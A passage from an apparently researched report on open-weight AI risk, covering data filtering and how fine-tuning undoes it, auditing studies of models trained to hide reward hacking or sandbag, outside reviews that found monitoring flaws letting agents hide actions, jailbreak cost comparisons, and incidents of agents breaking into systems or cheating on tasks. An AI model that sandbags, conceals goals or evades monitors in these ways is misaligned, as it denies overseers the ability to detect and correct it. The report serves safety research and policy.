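That is a big improvement, but it adds little to an attacker's computing bill. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filtering would take about $50 of computing time for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think the text would be harder to get than the computing time. The dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, but they admit that nobody knows how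 good an attacker's text would need to be.

Filtering has other weaknesses. A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for instance through a web search. A second defence, added after training, helped with this, but none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks. Filtering also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abuse. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about the dangerous subject, but found no convincing benefit.

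Because they published their models and training data, other researchers could continue the work. *Bergson* (2026) presents a tool for tracing a model's abilities back to the text that produced them. In one experiment, its developers retaught a filtered model the missing subject and calculated which tokens had helped it most. Leaving out the most influential 10 per cent of tokens raised the model's error about 20 times as much as leaving out 10 per cent at random. This could lead to filters that remove less of the harmless text, but the result so far comes from a research model. The experiment also needed the published training data, so the weights alone would not have been enough.

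Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data for AI models that learn the patterns in proteins. The models became worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins, with almost no loss on others. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost ability and cost at most about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. It filtered medical text out of the training data and regularly interrupted training with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. A model with a billion weights then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to *Deep Ignorance*, the computing cost of undoing the safeguard would rise from about $50 to $1,000. That would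 deter few serious attackers, but finding 20 times as much suitable text might be a bigger obstacle.

### Training a model in removable parts

Filtering removes knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers and security teams. To serve them too, a developer would have to train a separate model on the full data. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found a cheaper way. Their team came mainly from AE Studio, a technology company, and included two Anthropic researchers.

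One method adds small modules to a model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, for example, the virology module always learns from them, while the rest of the model learns from them only some of the time. Much of the specialised knowledge collects in the module, and the developer can later remove the module and most of that knowledge with it. A model with four modules can provide 16 combinations of abilities from a single training run.

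Roland and colleagues tested the method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. It performed about as well as training five separate models on filtered data, using a fifth of the computing power. It did better than filtering when labels were missing, as they often would be in real training data. With only half of the text labelled by subject, the filtered models learned as much about the removed subjects as an ordinary model learns in 85 per cent of its training, compared with 60 per cent for the modular model.

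This could give each side part of what it wants. A developer could publish a model without its dangerous modules and offer the complete version only to people it trusts. But Roland and colleagues tested resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens, a six-hundredth of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the knowledge. They also don't know whether the modules would stay separate after the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. The method may not work at all where harmful and useful abilities overlap heavily.

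### Sixteen unsolved problems

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists 16 problems that researchers would have to solve to manage these risks well.

| Stage | What researchers still need to find out |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data (3 problems) | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter huge datasets in many languages and media; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data |
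| Training that resists tampering (3) | How to remove knowledge so that fine-tuning doesn't quickly restore it; how to change a model's beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model from using harmful information it looks up |
| Testing altered models (4) | How to standardise the tests; which alterations reveal the worst case; which attacks and defences matter most; how to test thousands of models |
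| Releasing in stages (3) | Whether outsiders could reconstruct the parts a developer holds back; how to make a partly withheld model fast enough; whether special hardware or encryption could help |
| Tracing models after release (3) | How to mark a model so that the mark survives alteration; how to work out which models it descends from; how to prove how its developer trained it |

One reason to think open access improves safety research is that it allows independent testing. Researchers who develop tamper-resistant training methods often report that their models withstand malicious fine-tuning on thousands of examples. When other researchers attacked such models, even the best defences failed after several hundred fine-tuning steps. Without the weights, they couldn't have run these attacks, and developers might have relied on defences that didn't work.

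There is less evidence that developers use what researchers learn. The same paper examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Six mentioned choosing or filtering data for safety, though in some cases only for the later stages of training. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss reported tests of malicious fine-tuning, and none of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some developers may have used these methods without reporting it. If they didn't, the research has so far had little effect on the open models most people download.

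### Whether small models predict large ones

Most of the open models in the CSET sample had between 7 and 70 billion weights, a size that suits researchers with limited computing power. The language models in the filtering and modular experiments had at most 6.9 billion, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many. A safeguard that works on the smaller models may not work on a larger one that learns more from less text.

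Encouragingly, filtering removed relatively more of the unwanted ability from larger models when Roland and colleagues tested models of 50 million to 5 billion weights. Maiwald and colleagues found the same in protein models. The evidence is less consistent on how easily larger models regain the ability. In the protein models, restoring it took a larger share of the original training as size increased, but Rathi and Radford had found the opposite in GPT-2 models.

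When OpenAI's researchers studied gpt-oss, a much larger model with up to about 120 billion weights, they found that one form of filtering was ineffective. The model's size may not be the reason, since the details of the filtering also matter, and developers seldom publish enough of them for a comparison.

Releasing the weights of larger models reduces some of this uncertainty. DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the leading ones, and they can now use Kimi K3 if they can afford to run it. But nobody can filter the training data of a finished model. Testing filtering or removable modules at full scale requires training a leading model from scratch, which few organisations outside the large AI companies can afford. Even Roland and colleagues, who experimented with models of up to 5 billion weights, relied partly on computing power from Anthropic.

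## Whether outside examiners find what closed developers miss

A closed developer's staff can examine its models' weights, training data and logs whenever they like. Outsiders add to safety only if they find flaws that the staff missed, or push the company to fix flaws it had left alone. Researchers have tested examiners by hiding flaws in models and seeing who finds them. Evidence also comes from the growing record of what outsiders have found in commercial models.

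### Searching for planted flaws

In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, or exploiting mistakes in how training scores a model instead of doing what its developer wanted. Four teams who didn't know the objective searched for it, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result is encouraging, but four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helps. The same people also can't repeat the search, because they know the answer afterwards.

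Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, replaced the human teams with an AI agent they could run as often as they liked. They trained 56 versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit to it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

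The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using only ordinary chat. The three best tools raised this to between 52 and 58 per cent. They used another AI model to write many varied prompts, then fed these to the suspect model in unusual formats. This required more control over the model's input than a chatbot gives its users, but none of the tools examined the model's internals.

Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less. They raised the success rate from 40 to 47 per cent, on average, on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the strongest training against confession.

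Access to a model's internals may still be useful. The agent often ignored good tools, or found a clue and misread it. With one internal tool, it detected a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone, although it reached 15 of 16 with each of two prompting tools. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is also far from the strongest model available now, and a better one might learn more from the same evidence.

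Human auditors did badly in a harder game, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it hides how capable it is, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which hid their ability on some tests. The other three were honest but had been given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

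The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading the five models' answers, questioning them and using probes on their internal activity. They classified only one model correctly, missing one that was sandbagging and wrongly accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

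Training was nevertheless the most useful method. After training on a single correct example of the task, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. Some honest models improved too, so the auditors couldn't tell from an improvement alone whether a model had been sandbagging. But an examiner who wants to find out how dangerous a model is may only need to know its true ability.

The game had one team of auditors, and their opponents had trained the models to fool them. A model that learned to sandbag without its developer intending it might be easier to catch. Neither study compared outside examiners with a developer's own staff, who would know how the model was trained, so evidence for that comparison has to come from commercial models.

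### What outsiders have found in commercial models

In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI first thought the flaws were harmless because OpenAI's other protections blocked attackers from using them. After more work, it found a way around those protections, and the complete attack succeeded about half the time.

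From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the researchers it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. A METR staff member also found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic in three weeks of attacks on part of the company's internal monitoring and security.

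These are the clearest cases of outsiders finding what staff had missed. One or two people needed only a few weeks at each company, which suggests that the staff had missed a good deal.

FAR.AI's findings are harder to interpret. In July 2026 it tested the safeguards of four closed models against requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among other threats. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures each model by how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a reliable method of getting past its safeguards, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable methods for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and finding one would cost less than $300 on either model. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

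FAR.AI says every weakness it found was of a known type that other developers already defended against. The developers of the two weaker models may therefore have known about such weaknesses and not fixed them, in which case the problem was their priorities rather than their testing. Rohin Shah, director of safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because some ways around safeguards are more serious than others. FAR.AI warns that a model can pass its tests and still be insecure.

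These tests mainly contributed a comparison that developers had not provided. Developers had described their safeguards in their own terms, usually comparing them with those of their previous model. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that there is "remarkably little independent, systematic evidence" on how well safeguards work against realistic misuse.

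In December, the security startup Gray Swan published another comparison, a tracker of results from its own tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on tasks in 0.8 per cent of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. All three are closed. Several open-weight models were also among the worst. As with the software vendors that Schryen compared, whether a product is closed indicates little about how carefully its developer tests and repairs it.

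Outside testing can lead developers to fix their models, but the fixes don't always last, so an examiner who tests only once can miss later failures. FAR.AI says in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that OpenAI and Google made fixes after it tested whether their models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas. When it tested newer models in February 2026, those from OpenAI and Anthropic almost always refused on the most extreme topics, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request in the test, according to FAR.AI's *Red-Teaming & Evaluation*.

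### What developers found and when they told others

Closed developers do find serious problems themselves. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in internal alignment tests. The decision is good evidence that internal testing can work, but it doesn't show how many flaws those tests missed or whether other models passed narrowly.

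Developers have been slower to tell people already affected by a failure. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of this until September, according to the trade publication Information Age. In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported.

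A company can be late to disclose a failure because it didn't notice it or because it noticed and kept quiet. Better monitoring or an outsider reading the logs would help with failures that nobody has noticed. A reporting deadline would help when the company already knows. The length of the delay alone doesn't show which of these the company needs.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The cases show what kinds of things go wrong, and a company that publishes 19 is not necessarily less safe than one that publishes none. But readers can't tell from these cases how many others OpenAI left out, how it chose which to publish, or how many its monitoring failed to detect.

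In a November lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged a much larger number. He described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If those 80 include all 19 published cases, OpenAI had published less than a quarter of them, though the state may count incidents differently. Someone with access to OpenAI's internal records could check the number, which is one of the best reasons to give outsiders that access.

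### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The arrangements that followed differ greatly.

| Assessor | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly |
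| SecureBio at Anthropic | The August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Its findings, subject to redactions and delays |
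| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests and a handful of models | A report on released models only, subject to redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal activity of models, to help correct problems in training | Some of what it learns; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish information that would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it generally tries to share the architecture when an assessment really needs it. METR's team inside Anthropic also keeps its work from METR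 colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on.

OpenAI's assessors have less freedom. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve each of them. They can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it. This is a serious restriction because outsiders have no other way to learn about such models. Transluce will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's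 board and publicly report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

Apollo's team of six has four months to assess OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

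Critics have focused on whom the assessors can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help assessors find their blind spots, but that only two of the four organisations seemed able to speak to them. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

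Short visits have already limited one investigation. Mother Jones reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that three outside researchers who examined OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion had six days on site in total. They had so much material to read that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

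It is less clear how much redactions hide. METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report from 2025 and judged the company's redactions justified on balance. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. But after the summer's review of OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received only a broad summary. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected future reviews to be more transparent.

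Payment also affects independence. METR takes no money for its risk assessments, although it accepts free access to models, and Transluce takes none for its pilot. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture is large enough that it could afford to lose one client, but its evaluators would still have a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

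None of these arrangements has run long enough to show whether employee-like access finds more than a short visit does.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

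The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Mowshowitz writes that all three had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face intrusion.

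Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while helping an evaluator do useful work. To judge between them, an outsider would need to see the messages, the policies and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. Karl Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, draws a firmer conclusion in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), arguing that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing.

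Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell assessors. A rule that clearly stated what staff may share with an assessor, and protected those who followed it, would reduce this problem whoever was right. Balesni says that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already promised publicly. All three see the November terms as a retreat from that promise.

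### Estimating what nobody has found

A list of discovered flaws doesn't show how many remain. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose a developer's staff find 60 flaws in a model. Outsiders, searching separately, find 40, and 15 of these are already on the staff's list. The outsiders have found 25 flaws that the staff missed. They have also found 15 of the staff's 60, which is a quarter. If they found a quarter of all the flaws in the model, their 40 must be a quarter of the total, so the total is 160. As a formula, the estimate is

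*N* = (*a* × *b*) / *m* = (60 × 40) / 15 = 160

where *a* and *b* are the numbers that each group found and *m* is the number they share. Together they found 60 + 40 − 15 = 85 different flaws, so about 75 remain unfound.

The formula assumes that one group is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the other has found it. In practice, some flaws are easier for everyone to find than others, so the groups find more of the same flaws than they would by chance. This makes *m* too large and the estimate too low.

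Suppose the model has another 100 flaws that neither group's methods can detect. Both groups would still report the same numbers, and the formula would still give 160, but the true total would be 260, with 175 unfound.

Insiders and outsiders are likely to miss some of the same problems because they often use similar methods and increasingly search with the same AI models. In the sandbagging game, the team that prepared the models defeated methods based on reading the models' answers. Two groups that both relied on those methods could agree closely and both be wrong. A developer that wants to learn what it has missed should therefore choose examiners who work differently from its staff.

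If staff mainly studied a model's training while outsiders attacked its filters, the two groups would find fewer of the same flaws, and the estimate could be too high. If they had only 5 flaws in common, for example, the formula would give 480. Even if the searches were independent, chance could shift the overlap enough that numbers this small would be consistent with a total of anywhere from about 120 to 225. The estimate also counts trivial and dangerous flaws equally, so it is better to calculate it separately for serious flaws.

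The estimate requires both lists, and the developer holds one of them. An embedded assessor could compare the lists and publish the three totals without describing any flaw.

### Public weights or deep access

The access an examiner needs depends on the kind of flaw. FAR.AI tested closed models with their safeguards in place, as an attacker would encounter them. It could not have learned from the weights how well a company's filters and monitoring work. METR and Redwood needed access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and staff to find the flaws in its monitoring, and downloading a model's weights would not have given them that access.

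Examiners most need access to the model itself when they are looking for hidden abilities and tendencies. The auditors in the sandbagging game made their best progress once they could train the models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's predecessor as saying, similarly, that it could not reliably judge GPT-4's risks without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning. A closed developer can let an examiner do both on the developer's computers without publishing anything.

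Developers of open-weight models need this kind of examiner too. The UK AI Security Institute counts audits with full access to a model among the most important methods for managing these models' risks, because testers can alter the model to find out the worst it could do. The audit has to take place while the weights are still private if it is to inform the decision to release them.

Good scrutiny doesn't require public weights, but public weights let outsiders test a model without the developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek's and Qwen's open models done without any company involvement, whereas METR evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with the companies. The nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2 and found that it refused none of the cyber-attack or sensitive biology tasks, according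 to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Z.AI had published no safety framework for the model and didn't answer journalists' questions. Other groups can check SaferAI's result because the weights are public.

Private access can replace public weights only if the developer doesn't choose the examiners, decide whom they may talk to, or prevent them from writing about certain models. Transluce's terms at OpenAI meet none of these conditions. METR's terms at Anthropic are much better, although Anthropic still chose METR. A legal right of access for qualified examiners could remove the developer's control while the weights stayed closed. Without such a right, public weights are the only form of access that a developer cannot later take away.

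## What tests before release can show

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know what is wrong with the model and how much harm other people could do with the weights. Dario Amodei wants tests to estimate that harm before release. Developers, governments and nonprofits have tested enough open models since 2025 to give a fair idea of how well such tests would work.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

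How often an open model refuses unsafe requests reveals little about its danger, because anyone can remove the refusals. Developers nonetheless used to rely on refusal rates to estimate the danger of a release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to find out the worst that someone could do with the weights of gpt-oss before the company published them in August 2025. They made the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with existing models.

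The researchers imagined an attacker who had expert staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but could not train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, which reduced its general ability only slightly, and then trained it further in each field. The cybersecurity training used 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

In biology, the altered model scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on three of four internal tests and one point above it on the fourth. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It also scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's open R1 model with a web browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On most of the internal tests, at least one open model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss.

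The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The altered model never scored above o3, and neither could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to biological risk but would not significantly advance what models could do, and it published the weights.

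The comparison has biases in both directions. The researchers didn't retrain the rival open models, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from them, which made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. In biology, they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent what attackers could get by tricking the public version. If o3's safeguards worked well, attackers could get less than this from the public version, and gpt-oss added more risk than the comparison suggests.

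### A baseline that moves

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI used its own framework to judge the release against a "moving target", without outside oversight. SecureBio and METR gave feedback on the study, but OpenAI chose the standard and made the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

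The best closed models improved quickly. In 2025, neither the open model gpt-oss nor the closed model o3 could complete an attack on a simulated network unaided. By July 2026, the open model Kimi K3 could occasionally complete one on a network of about 20 computers, but was still well behind the best closed models. If developers had to show only that an open model was weaker than the best closed one, both gpt-oss and Kimi K3 would have passed, although Kimi K3 was far more capable.

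A fixed limit would avoid this problem. OpenAI had one, a "High" level for models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had judged o3 to be below that level, which made o3 a reasonable baseline. But in July 2025 OpenAI had started treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. With ChatGPT Agent as the baseline, OpenAI could have justified a more dangerous release as "no worse than existing models". Wallace and colleagues themselves advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

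### What outside testers found in 2026

Several organisations tested Chinese open models in the summer and autumn of 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out in July, about three weeks after the model was released. The same month, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3 together. They published the results four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

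Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the model by Anthropic, a competitor. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives more of Anthropic's figures. The security firm Irregular also tested the model, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (The Straits Times).

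Several of the tests used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, or exploit. A full exploit lets the attacker run any code on the target.

| Test | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | 21% on ExploitBench, against 57% for Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos Preview | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of 10 ExploitBench tasks; answered more sensitive biology questions than US models did |
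| SaferAI on GLM-5.2 | A few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks | Refused none of the tasks |
| UK AISI / CAISI on Kimi K3 | On average, reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack, against 28.5 for the best US models; 0 full exploits in 41 tasks, against an average of 20 | Did not prevent it from attempting attacks |
| Anthropic on GLM-5.3 | Full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview | Simple techniques got past them 64–100% of the time |
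| Irregular on GLM-5.3 | Completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once | Refused none of the attack tasks |

The results on refusals seem to conflict because the testers asked for different things. CAISI stated a harmful purpose in its openly malicious requests but not in its ExploitBench tasks. A model's refusal rate therefore depends heavily on how testers word the request. CAISI didn't test copies with their safeguards removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

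Refusals can also make ability harder to measure. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber test, The Next Web reports. In the Kimi K3 comparison, the two institutes switched off the safeguards around the closed US models. This made the comparison of ability fairer, but the public can use those models only with the safeguards on. An attacker might therefore get further with Kimi K3 than with a more capable model that keeps refusing.

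The simulated network in that test was also easier to attack than a real one, because it had a path deliberately built into it, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. No full exploits in 41 tasks is consistent with a rate of up to about 7 per cent on similar tasks.

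Scores from different testers are hard to compare. The best closed models produced full exploits in about half of the tasks in the joint test, whereas Claude Mythos Preview did so in 14 per cent of attempts in Anthropic's testing. The testers may have used different models or given them different tools and amounts of time. Testers agree more on broad rankings. CAISI, UK AISI and Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* all found GLM-5.2 roughly as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from four months earlier, though Irregular found GLM-5.2 less reliable.

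The timing of the tests is a more basic problem. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). But CAISI didn't publish its assessment until 17 September, and Anthropic published its own on 29 September. The weights were already public by then, so the results came too late to stop the release. The institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, but they ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted it. They based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

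### The safety gap

FAR.AI measures how much an ordinary test can miss by a model's "safety gap", the difference between the dangerous abilities the model shows with its safeguards intact and those it shows after someone removes the safeguards. Its paper *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reports that the gap grew with model size in tests of biochemical and cyber abilities on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion weights.

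Suppose a small model gives useful answers to 2 per cent of dangerous questions with its safeguards on and 20 per cent with them off. A larger model also answers 2 per cent with them on, but 70 per cent with them off. Removing the safeguards raises the rate by 18 percentage points for the small model and 68 for the larger one, but the two would look equally safe if they were tested only as released.

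In the gpt-oss study, the released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it always refused, but the altered version outscored human experts.

A small gap doesn't make a model safe. A model that never refused anything would have a gap of zero, and GLM-5.2 would have had almost none on SaferAI's tasks. For a decision about open weights, the ability that remains without safeguards matters more. The gap is useful mainly for showing how much tests with the safeguards on understate that ability. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers estimate the gap before training, when they can still change the model's size or the data it learns from.

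### Testing people instead of models

A model can do well on a test and still be little help to a person. In early 2025 o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but as METR (2026) points out, it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work. Researchers run uplift trials to find out. In the most reliable trials, they decide at random who gets to use a model, so any other differences between the two groups are due to chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using "uplift" to name a type of study because the word doesn't specify the design or what the researchers measured.

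*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of AI assistance in a biology laboratory, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual filters on dangerous topics, while the other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked with a harmless virus on tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

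Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without it, and there were too few successes to show much about whether AI helped. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, but a difference that large could have arisen by chance. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

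Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models on novices like these. But a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 per cent completion rate.

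The effect was much larger when novices worked only at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, and 47 with scientific and programming experience did coding tasks. Across eight sets of tests, people with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. Models may help novices more with knowledge than with practical skills. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

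These results do not set an upper limit on the risk. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models and people's skill in using them keep improving, and someone could build better tools around the models. A trained biologist might also gain more from AI than a novice. On the other hand, the study left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which could make a real attempt harder.

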